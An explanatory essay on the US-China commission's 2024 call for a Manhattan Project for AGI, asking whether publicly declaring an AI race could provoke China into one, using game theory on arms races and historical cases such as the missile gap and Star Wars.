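# Calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI and the risk of a self-fulfilling race

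## The proposal and the objection

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises the US Congress on China, proposed that the United States race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. In the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commission asked Congress to fund an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

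Criticism began the same day. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence", mainly disputing that China was racing at all. Other critics say China may not be racing now but could start if the American government loudly announces a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that Beijing "may feel compelled to do so if the AI race narrative takes hold". This second criticism holds only if the commission was wrong about China, because an American announcement could not start a race that China was already running as hard as it could.

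### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter in this dispute. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defines AGI as AI that is as good as or better than humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Rendall and colleagues require only that a system match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that met the commission's standard would already be close to what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The commission's race to AGI is therefore hard to distinguish from a race to superintelligence, and critics often argue against it as if it were one.

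Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could surpass humans by as much as humans surpass frogs or fieldmice. No one has yet publicly demonstrated such a system, but by November 2026 the term was in use well beyond philosophy. Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, and he expected coming models to automate AI research and improve themselves.

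Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. The usual argument for a fast one starts from the fact that AI research is itself cognitive work, so an AI good enough at cognitive work can do the research that produces its successor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote this down as a ratio:

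rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists further improvement. At first humans supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so every improvement also adds to the optimization power behind the next one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on this chapter, Bostrom argued that this growth could produce a fast or medium takeoff by itself and that recalcitrance would probably fall as well, so he thought a slow takeoff possible but less likely. (His labels differ a little from the ones above. Fast meant days or less, and medium meant months or years.) *Superintelligence 6* calls the argument one of the most controversial in the book and disagrees with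 it.

An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff driven by AI improving AI. Sceptics mainly doubt that ideas are the bottleneck. In the version of this objection that Rendall and colleagues report, even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before they change anything, and AI would not obviously speed up those steps.

The value of coming first depends partly on the speed of takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Suppose two countries are six months apart and each moves through takeoff at a steady pace. If takeoff lasts ten years, the follower will be 95% of the way through when the leader reaches superintelligence. If it lasts three months, the leader will have superintelligence for three months before the follower reaches even human-level AI.

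A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would have to meet two conditions to provide one militarily. It would have to bring a very rapid or sudden leap in military capability, because gradual gains would give other states time to build their own systems or to see what is coming and interfere. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to strike back after an attack. Superintelligence might not meet either condition. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers expect espionage to erase any lead before its holder can use it.

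A government that accepts both conditions, however, would find coming second intolerable, because it would expect to live under the winner's terms with no later chance to catch up. A government that expects the technology to spread gradually through many economies, much as in the Industrial Revolution, has less to fear, since a country that starts late can still keep rough military parity. The wish to be first therefore depends heavily on a view about how fast AGI would develop, even when nobody states that view. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described the commission's project as one "to be the first to achieve artificial general intelligence", but did not discuss takeoff.

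### What a crash program is

A crash program is a national effort with very large funds, top priority and a single goal. The Manhattan Project is the standard case, and it too began with fear of a rival. From 1939, some scientists worried that Germany might be building an atomic bomb and urged the United States to speed up its own research. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. Nobody knew which way of making the fuel would succeed, so the Army, which ran the project, built plants for both uranium, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and plutonium, at Hanford in Washington State. The first test came in July 1945, and the project ended in 1946. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison written for Congress, puts the cost at $2.2 billion over five fiscal years, or about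 $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million. In its peak year the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP). In a $30 trillion economy, 0.4% of GDP would be about $120 billion a year.

Stine asked whether energy research could follow the same model. Besides money, she looked at the perceived threat, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the result. Energy research did badly on the last two. Its several goals sometimes conflicted, and its customers were private, whereas the bomb's only customer was the government. AGI seems to fall in between. Its advocates have a threat in mind and, nominally, a single goal. But people can disagree for years about whether a system is AGI, whereas a test can show whether a bomb works. The companies that build AI also already sell it to millions of private customers.

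The Manhattan Project was also kept secret, even from most of Congress, while the commission called for its successor in a published report that anyone in Beijing could read. This is the difference that troubles the critics.

### What a rival believes, and what a state says

A rival government acts on what it thinks about AI, whether or not it is right. Katzke and Futerman make this explicit: a state that did not know superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage would have no motive to race for it. (A government is of course many people. What "it" believes is shorthand for what the people who set its priorities believe.) At least three separate beliefs go into such a motive:

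- AGI is near.
- Takeoff will be fast.
- The winner will gain a decisive advantage.

In American writing about the race, these usually appear together, but a government can accept some without the others. It can expect AGI within a few years but see it as a very good industrial technology, and so invest heavily without believing that a few months' lead could settle everything. Something like this view may be common among Chinese AI companies. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, had the impression that they were "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", slang for believing that AGI is coming but not superintelligence. This is one observer's impression, and it concerns companies rather than the state.

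Other combinations are just as coherent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the overall forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the respondents also saw at least a 50% chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times faster within five years of AI outdoing humans at most tasks. Someone who accepts both answers expects very rapid change, but not for a long time, and has little reason to start a crash program this year. A government could also expect AGI soon and a fast takeoff, and still trust its submarines and missiles to keep any winner from dictating to it.

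Believing in a decisive advantage also means assuming that the winner will control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues dwell on the possibility that nobody will control it. A government that took this seriously could believe that takeoff will be fast and its results overwhelming, and want to stay out of a race for that reason.

Perception matters a great deal on the American side, too. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues this is because the desired lead depends much more on how threatening China seems than on benchmark results.

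A government also has to decide what to do with its own beliefs. It can reveal them publicly, downplay them by understating how much it thinks the prize is worth, or conceal them by keeping quiet and hiding evidence such as budgets, hiring and construction. If it downplays them, others may later discover that its statements were false. Concealing them avoids false statements but requires keeping the evidence hidden.

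A government might expect AGI within five years, a takeoff of a few months and a winner who can dictate to everyone else. It reveals these beliefs if its president states them on television and asks for money. It downplays them if ministers who hold them talk about AI only as a help to factories and hospitals. It conceals them if it says nothing, moves the work into a classified budget and tells its scientists to stop publishing. It can also treat the three beliefs differently, for example by announcing that AGI is close but discussing domination only in closed meetings. President Trump did roughly the reverse with the line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote. He announced that the prize goes to the winner without hinting at when AGI will arrive or how fast the takeoff will be.

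### The objection in its shortest form

A declaration is a public statement by a government, or by a body close to it, that it is racing to AGI or should be. The commission's recommendation counts as one, although the commission only advises and Congress was free to ignore it. With that term in place, the objection needs four premises:

1. The rival is able to race to AGI but is not racing.
2. Without a declaration, it will go on holding back.
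3. After a declaration, it will race.
4. The declaring state is worse off with the rival racing, even after counting whatever the declaration gained it, such as money and public support.

Therefore the declaring state does better not to declare.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the commission has to reject a premise, and each premise can be disputed. The defender could argue that China is already racing, that it is about to start for its own reasons, or that it ignores what American commissions say. They could also argue that an open national effort would speed up the United States so much that it would be better off in a race on those terms than continuing without one.

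The opening premise describes an indifferent rival, a state that could race but does not because it doubts the prize or does not feel threatened. Critics of the commission generally consider China one. Rendall and colleagues call it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing "along other axes of progress".

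A declaration could end the restraint in two ways, corresponding to those two reasons for holding back. First, a government that had thought of AI as useful machinery could learn that the richest country in the world regards it as the key to dominance, and reconsider. Second, a government that already saw this potential, but was content not to pursue it as long as others didn't, could learn that another country now is. Katzke and Futerman think states are in this second position with respect to superintelligence. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that everyone held back and races only if it expects the other to race.

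The difference affects what a government could do after a careless declaration. Fear of an opponent can in principle fade if the opponent stops and proves it, but it is much harder to see how anyone would persuade a government to forget that the prize exists.

The four premises count against publicly calling for a race, but not against racing. Someone who accepted all of them could conclude that the United States should build AGI as fast as possible and keep quiet about it. Katzke and Futerman would reject that conclusion. They argue that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power war only if its adversaries do not understand what is at stake, if it can hide the work, or if its adversaries believe they can win. They doubt that work on the scale required could be hidden. A public declaration would end both the adversaries' ignorance and the secrecy. The state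 could then avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals believed they could win, which would mean a close race that it may well lose.

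## How a claim about a race can start one: the theory, 1948 to 2012

The objection to the commission's proposal depends on the claim that a rival will race once it hears a declaration. The reasoning behind that claim is much older than the dispute over AI and starts with a story about a bank.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes a fictional bank, the Last National Bank, that is sound in 1932. A false rumor spreads that it can't pay its depositors, and one Wednesday they crowd the lobby to withdraw their money. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a better reason to withdraw too. By the end of Thursday, the withdrawals have left the bank unable to pay, as the rumor claimed.

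Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. This can happen only in human affairs, because people react to predictions about themselves, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

One of Merton's examples was an arms race. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help cause the war. The people who predicted it can then cite the war as proof that they were right, which Merton called a "reign of error". Similarly, if Beijing started a crash AI program a year after Washington announced one, the commission could cite it as evidence that China had always meant to race.

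Merton's main subject was racial prejudice, where he could check whether exclusion had caused the behavior used to justify it. White trade unionists excluded Black workers as strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with few jobs except strikebreaking. Black strikebreaking almost disappeared where unions began to admit Black workers, so the exclusion had been the cause. Nobody can run that test on a race to AGI, because it would mean repeating the same year without the declaration. Merton also noted that some prophecies defeat themselves, since a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. A prediction of a race could therefore start one or help to avert one, depending on who hears it and what they want.

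The rumor in Merton's story is about the bank, while the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) describes a rumor about the other depositors, that more of them are about to withdraw their money than the bank can cope with. This second rumor can lead even someone who knows the bank is sound to withdraw their money. "China is racing to AGI" is a similar claim because it is about what a competitor will do.

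### Reassurance or deterrence

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of how wars begin in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, states that want only safety arm against one another, and each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. In the deterrence model, an aggressor goes ahead because it doubts that anyone will resist. Course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare call the models "similar in kind and opposite in substance". In both, governments wrongly expect their policies to make the other side comply, but the mistaken policy is toughness in the spiral model and softness in the deterrence model. The models therefore lead to opposite advice, and following it in the wrong situation often makes things worse.

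Declaring that the United States will win the race to AGI looks sensible under the deterrence model, because it might persuade a rival not to try, but under the spiral model it confirms the rival's fears.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. A group of hunters will eat well if everyone stays in place to trap a stag, but if any one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer stag to rabbit, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that somebody else will. Jervis pointed out that a hunter who voices this fear makes the others suspect that he is about to leave. They then become more likely to leave themselves, which gives him a good reason to go. The critics of the commission make essentially this argument about China.

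Jervis also wrote that a state can encourage restraint by understating what it would gain from exploiting the other side and what it would lose if the other side exploited it, and by showing that it expects cooperation. A call for a crash program usually does the opposite, because its advocates have to convince the public that winning would bring enormous gains, that losing would be a disaster and that the rival is already racing.

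Jervis thought governments are bad at seeing this because they assume their own peaceful purposes are obvious, so when a rival objects to their weapons, they take the objection as proof that the rival is aggressive. He also warned that a government too alert to spirals may mistake a real aggressor for a frightened neighbor, as Britain did with Hitler. The spiral model alone therefore can't settle whether the commission was wrong, because that depends on what sort of rival China is.

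In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complained that Jervis' book never specified what a spiral consists of. Game theory is one way to specify it.

### An assurance game in numbers

The stag hunt is an assurance game, or trust dilemma, which is the kind of game Katzke and Futerman see in superintelligence. The table gives invented payoffs for two states, with A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
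|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will hold back. Then A can expect:

- from holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from racing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Holding back is better if 4*p* is greater than 2*p* + 1, which is true when *p* is above 50%. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will hold back. A expects 2.8 from holding back and 2.4 from racing, so it holds back. Then B's president gives a speech about winning the race, and A lowers its estimate to 40%. Now A expects 1.6 from holding back and 1.8 from racing, so it races, even though B's laboratories may have done nothing different. If B can follow the same reasoning, it will expect A to race and will race as well, and both will end up with 1 instead of 4.

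The 50% threshold depends on the payoffs. Jervis thought such situations are driven above all by the fear of exploitation, meaning the fear of holding back while the other side does not. Suppose A comes to believe that losing a race to AGI would mean domination by the winner, so that holding back alone is worth −3 rather than 0. Holding back is now worth 7*p* − 3, which beats racing only if *p* is above 80%. The 70% confidence that was enough before is now too low, even though A's opinion of B has not changed.

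If the payoff for racing alone in the original table rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is always exactly 1 more than the 4*p* from holding back. Racing is now a dominant strategy, better whatever the other side does, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Even if B promises restraint and A fully believes it, A will still race, because 5 is more than 4. A belligerent speech likewise does no harm, because both sides would have raced anyway.

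Jervis noted that players who expect to meet again indefinitely can escape a prisoner's dilemma, since each can punish the other later. This offers less reassurance about AGI, because a winner with a decisive advantage might prevent any later round. Much of the dispute about declarations therefore depends on whether the governments involved value the lone winner's prize at closer to 3 or closer to 5. If they value it at closer to 5, only something that changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable treaty, can help.

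### How small doubts spread

Two governments that know they are in an assurance game have no obvious reason to race, because each can see that mutual restraint is best for everyone. The economists Baliga and Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that rational governments can still end up in an arms race if neither is quite sure what the other wants.

In the model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, which includes politics and conscience as well as money, but not the other's. If both hold back, each gets zero. A government that builds always bears its cost, and gains μ if the other holds back. A government that holds back while the other builds loses *d*. The two costs are independent and always smaller than *d*, so any government would rather build than be the only one to hold back. A government whose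 cost is below μ builds whatever the other does, though such governments can be very rare.

Suppose costs range evenly from 0 to 10, with *d* = 12 and μ = 0.5. Then 5% of possible governments are always-builders. A government with a cost of 1 is not an always-builder, but its rival might be. If it holds back, it has a 5% chance of losing 12, an expected loss of 0.6. If it builds, it bears its cost of 1 and has a 95% chance of gaining 0.5, an expected loss of 0.525. So it builds, as does every government with a cost up to about 1.08, which raises the share of builders to 11%. Governments with slightly higher costs can work this out too, so the share rises to 17%, 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69% and 84%, and at the next step every government builds.

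Baliga and Sjöström proved that this happens whenever *F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the chance that a government's cost is no higher than *c*. They call this inequality the multiplier condition. It fails if governments with low costs are rare enough, because then most governments are unlikely to meet one and the chain stops partway. The chain does not require anyone to make a speech, but it does require mutual uncertainty, so it cannot run if one side's preferences are public knowledge.

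If the two sides tried to talk their way out of a race, they would be relying on cheap talk, which means statements that carry no penalty and bind nobody. Such talk reveals little about intentions here, because every government wants the other to hold back, including one that intends to build. In the assurance game above, a side that races gets 3 if it has persuaded its opponent to hold back and only 1 if it has not, so it has a reason to sound peaceful.

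Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which talk works. They divided governments into the very tough, who have the lowest costs and include all the always-builders, the fairly tough, and the normal, who have the highest costs. Normal governments speak softly and mean it. Very tough governments speak softly as well, in order to catch the other side unarmed. The fairly tough speak aggressively, because they care most about matching what the other side does and an aggressive message removes the doubt about it. What follows depends on the pair of messages:

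- After two soft messages, normal governments hold back and very tough ones build.
- After two aggressive messages, neither side builds, since both have shown that they are not always-builders.
- After one of each, both sides build.

When both governments send soft messages, tensions ease because each can rule out that the other is fairly tough. This leaves a gap in the range of possible costs, and fear cannot spread across it. If governments that always build are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost zero.

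This result gives some support to the critics of declarations, since one aggressive message is enough to make both sides build, even if the other side answered softly. But in this equilibrium the most dangerous governments are the ones that sound friendly, so aggressive talk can't simply be read as a sign of danger. The result also depends on fairly generous assumptions, namely that both sides speak before they decide, always-builders are very rare, and the gain from building alone is small. Baliga and Sjöström say that their results on talk do not apply where a first strike brings a large advantage. They also point out that there is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages.

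### When a third party speaks

A model from 2012 comes closer to the commission's position, since the commission was neither the American government nor a neutral observer. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström added a third player, the "extremist", who can only send a public message. Everyone knows what this player wants. A hawkish extremist in country A wants A to act aggressively and country B to stay peaceful. The extremist knows A's true cost of acting aggressively, but B does not.

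B takes such a message seriously even though everybody knows the speaker's agenda. The hawk also dislikes aggression by B, so provoking B is worthwhile only if it changes what A does. It does so only if A is wavering, meaning that A would stay peaceful if left alone but will act aggressively if it expects B to. B therefore infers from the provocation that A is wavering and about to turn aggressive. B prepares for this, and A, expecting B to prepare, does turn aggressive.

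A second invented example shows the size of the effect. Costs again range evenly from 0 to 10, the loss from staying peaceful alone is 6, and the gain from acting aggressively alone is 2. Governments with costs below 2 are now always aggressive, and those with costs above 6 are always peaceful. Without the extremist, each side is aggressive 33% of the time. With the extremist, a provocation occurs in about 10% of cases. After a provocation, A is always aggressive and B is aggressive 60% of the time. Across all cases, A's chance of aggression rises from 33% to 44%.

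The hawk's silence also does harm, because B learns from it that A is not a waverer. Waverers would mostly have stayed peaceful, so the remaining possibilities are worse on average, and B's chance of aggression rises slightly, to 35%. Baliga and Sjöström proved in general that both countries would be better off without the extremist's messages, even if A is very hawkish itself. A dovish extremist has no influence here, because it would send the calming message every time and nobody would learn anything from it.

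A and B may find it hard to agree to ignore the provocation. If B suggests it, A may suspect a trick, because B would like A to stand down whatever B plans to do. Leaders who fail to respond may also look weak at home and lose office. In a version of the model that rewards B's leader for responding, Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which no peaceful agreement can hold after a provocation.

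The commission fits this model only partly. It had no power to act, it spoke in public, and it wanted the United States to race. But Beijing would have learned something new from its report only if the commissioners knew more than Beijing did about what Congress and the president would do, and they may not have. Baliga and Sjöström discuss an extremist who doesn't know its own government's intentions. If tensions are low, a provocation by such a speaker can backfire, leaving A peaceful while B turns aggressive. In the commission's case, Beijing would start a program even though Congress never funded the American one.

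The result also requires that aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other, as in an assurance game. If it makes backing down more attractive instead, a hawkish extremist has no influence. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, a later paper (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), derives when each case holds in a simple bargaining game. In that game, aggression encourages aggression if the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. A fast takeoff would give the first mover a large advantage, but the losses from conflict between nuclear powers would not be small, so it is hard to say which case a race to AGI would resemble.

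### Drawing attention to the prize

In these models, both sides already know what the weapon is worth. An indifferent rival may not know, and a declaration can alert it to the weapon's value.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) used the term "attention hazard" for the danger that drawing attention to a powerful idea increases risk, even when the idea is already public. An adversary looking for ways to do harm has far too many to examine, so a country that talks mainly about defending itself against viral attacks suggests that viruses are a better place to look than explosives. Suppressing discussion can have the same effect, because someone who notices the attempt will conclude that there is something worth hiding.

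Chinese officials had been able to read about AGI for years before 2024, along with thousands of other technology forecasts. The commission's recommendation may have helped them decide which forecast to take seriously. Whether it did is an empirical question, and a government with its own AI researchers might have learned nothing from it.

Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers only true information, whereas Merton's prophecies start out false. A declaration can involve both. The claim that China is racing may be false when an American commission makes it, then become true because the commission made it. The claim that whoever gets AGI first will dominate can't become true in this way, because believing a technology is decisive doesn't make it so. If that claim is true, declaring it gives the rival valuable information, and if it is false, two countries may spend enormous sums pursuing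 an advantage that doesn't exist.

Bostrom also gave a reason why a leading country might lose by hurrying. If secrets leak faster when the technological gap is wide, faster research may not lengthen the lead and may only bring both countries to more destructive weapons sooner. A country comfortably ahead might then prefer to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. He thought a leader could also succeed by making discoveries quickly enough to stay a few steps ahead of the leaks.

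### Fear and belief together

The following example, which is illustrative and not an estimate of anything, combines a rival's fear of the speaker with its belief in the prize. A rival starts a crash program if

*q* × *s* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that AGI is near and decisive, *s* is the chance that the other side will race to it and use it against the rival, *r* is the share of the resulting loss that the rival could avert by racing, *L* is the size of that loss, and *C* is the cost of the program. All of these are the rival's own estimates. Let *L* = 100, *r* = 0.4 and *C* = 5.

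| What the declaration changes | *q* | *s* | *q* × *s* × *r* × *L* | Does the rival race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |
| Only fear of the speaker | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.8 | No |
| Only belief in the prize | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | No |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.9 | 7.2 | Yes |

Fear triples the product and belief in the prize quadruples it. Neither is enough alone, but together they multiply it by twelve. While *q* stays at 0.05, fear can't be enough, because the product would be only 2 even if the rival were certain that the other side would race and attack it. A government that thinks AGI is fantasy can therefore stay calm even when a hostile power is spending heavily on it.

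The effect of a speech also depends on what the rival already believes. A rival that has long distrusted the speaker may already put *s* at 0.9, and it would race as soon as *q* passed about 14%, so a speech that only praised the technology could start it racing. If a declaration has raised both numbers and later reassurance brings *s* back to 0.3, the product falls to 2.4 and the rival no longer has a reason to race, although it still believes in the prize.

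The deterrence model affects *r*. Suppose the declaration describes an effort so large that the rival doubts it could catch up, and *r* drops from 0.4 to 0.2. With both other numbers raised, the product is 3.6, and the rival stays out. A defender of the commission could hope for this outcome, but it would be fragile, because a rival that can't win by racing might turn to espionage or sabotage, which the formula leaves out. The formula also omits anything the rival hopes to gain by winning, which would make racing more attractive, and the chance that nobody can control what the winner builds, which might make it less attractive.

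The formula also covers only one decision, and the other side will react to that decision. If the rival starts a crash program, the country that made the declaration will raise its own estimate of *s*. That country may have only been debating a program until then, but now it has much better reason to start one.

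## Past claims that moved a rival, 1939 to 2001

Historians can now compare several famous claims about arms races with what the other side was actually doing. This provides a rough test of the theory that such claims move a rival by making it fear its opponent or by convincing it that the prize is real.

### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic program. *Are you really in a race*, an essay warning against wrongly assuming there is a race to AGI, attributes this reversal to fear of Germany. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and the scientists who had fled Hitler saw no reason to think Germany would lose its lead and dreaded even a temporary German monopoly on the bomb.

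No German official had announced a race. Germany considered a crash program but decided against it in June 1942. According to the essay, Albert Speer, who ran armaments production, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Their estimate was about right, since the Americans tested their bomb three years later. Other weapons also needed the labor and raw materials, and the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, could not rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. German research continued but never became an industrial effort like the Manhattan Project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Roosevelt gave final approval to the American project six months after Germany's decision.

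Preston (2017) writes that the Allies did not know this until shortly before Germany surrendered, because their intelligence came in fragments from many sources. The British may have had an early hint. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, claims that by mid-1942 British intelligence knew where a Norwegian plant was sending its heavy water, a material used in reactor research. The shipments went to just two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested small experiments. The British reportedly did not tell the Americans. Even if they had, evidence of a small program would not have ruled out a larger hidden one.

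This uncertainty explains why work went on until May 1945. Hitler being the only one with the bomb would be so dangerous that even a small chance of it could justify an enormous program. After Germany surrendered, that reason was gone, but the plants existed and the war with Japan continued. In July, Szilárd and about 70 other scientists petitioned the U.S. government to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and reminded it that the original purpose had been defense against Germany. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month.

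*Are you really in a race* suggests that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The estimate is a guess, but spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project would certainly have been harder to justify in peacetime.

Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, without either side declaring a race. Wellerstein (2013) explains in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* that much of the project's secrecy was meant to keep Germany from learning of it. The race with Germany never took place, but the Soviet Union, then an ally, learned of the project through spies and tested its own bomb in 1949.

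### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). That autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites, Sputnik 1 and 2. On February 5, 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. He also falsely bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. When his son asked why he said this, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

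Many Americans did. Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal history of the episode by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), report that a June 1959 paper by agency analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact. The main intelligence estimate, completed the following winter, gave these forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers:

| Date | Actual | Intelligence community | Air Force |
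|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

For mid-1961, the community's forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. The Arms Control Association puts the true number even lower at the end of 1960, at two deployed missiles.

There was already evidence against a Soviet crash program. A panel of missile experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by July 1959, but there had been only 25 by late August, and the panel concluded that the pace was "deliberate". CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they could find no trace of anything on that scale. By April 1960, a working group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. The Air Force replied that the searches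 were missing the evidence, an argument that another failed search could not refute. The U-2 spy plane that the Soviets shot down in May 1960 was on its way to photograph some of the suspected sites, and its loss ended such flights over the Soviet Union.

Satellites began supplying photographs that August. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his American and British handlers that Khrushchev's great ICBM program hardly existed. That September, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* attributed the low number of Soviet ICBMs to a decision to deploy few of the cumbersome first-generation missiles and wait for better ones. It forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure. At the time of the estimate, the United States had about forty ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four.

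Khrushchev's boasts worked by frightening American officials, who already believed that missiles mattered. He could boast without building the missiles, but the satellites and test flights were real, which made the false claim about production easier to believe. The boasts also suited the Air Force, which stood to gain from high estimates, and John F. Kennedy, who was running for president in 1960 and preferred the Air Force's numbers to the ones the Eisenhower administration gave him. Until January 1960, official figures also described how many missiles the Soviets could build, which listeners easily mistook for how many they would build. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concluded that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but not caused it.

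The bluff left Khrushchev worse off. He had frightened the United States into speeding up its missile buildup, by around five years in the rough judgment of *Are you really in a race*, without having the force that might have deterred it. In October 1961 a senior American official, Roswell Gilpatric, signaled in a speech that Washington knew there was no gap. Soviet deployments then grew quickly, reaching 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, according to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian. Some of that growth would have come anyway, since the better missiles were already in development. In a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, his defense secretary called the gap a "myth" that had done great harm (JFK Library, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*).

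### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan announced a plan to develop defenses that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars. The Soviet government immediately accused the United States of trying to take away its ability to retaliate after a first strike.

Behind the scenes, the Soviet Union did very little at first. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defense industry. The commission that oversaw military production scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none was connected with Reagan's plan. Internal estimates did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985.

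Soviet engineers had good reason to doubt the technology. They had worked on high-power lasers for missile defense in the 1970s, and the government ended that program in 1978 because the lasers did not perform well enough. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov now concluded that even prototypes of such weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

Soviet weapons builders were more enthusiastic, because they could use an American program to argue for funding their own. In July 1985 the leadership approved two packages of their proposals, which included ground-based defenses, space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. This was less of a matching race than it appeared on paper. Most of the projects were older than SDI, and one package covered nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite, including the Mir space station. The leadership funded research but did not commit to deploying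 anything.

The history of Skif, an anti-satellite laser project begun in 1976, shows how weak the commitment was. In 1985 the government ordered a test spacecraft for the following year, but it did not fly until May 1987. Before the launch, officials removed every experiment that resembled a weapons test to avoid damaging arms talks with the United States. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, and by September work on its successor had stopped.

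By then the Soviet Union had a cheaper way to counter SDI. In July 1987 its planners proposed aids for getting warheads through a defense, engines that would shorten the most vulnerable part of a missile's flight, and weapons to attack the satellites the American system would depend on. Most of this used proven technology. The missile countermeasures were contingency plans that the Soviet Union never carried out, but having them gave its leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions without first getting limits on SDI.

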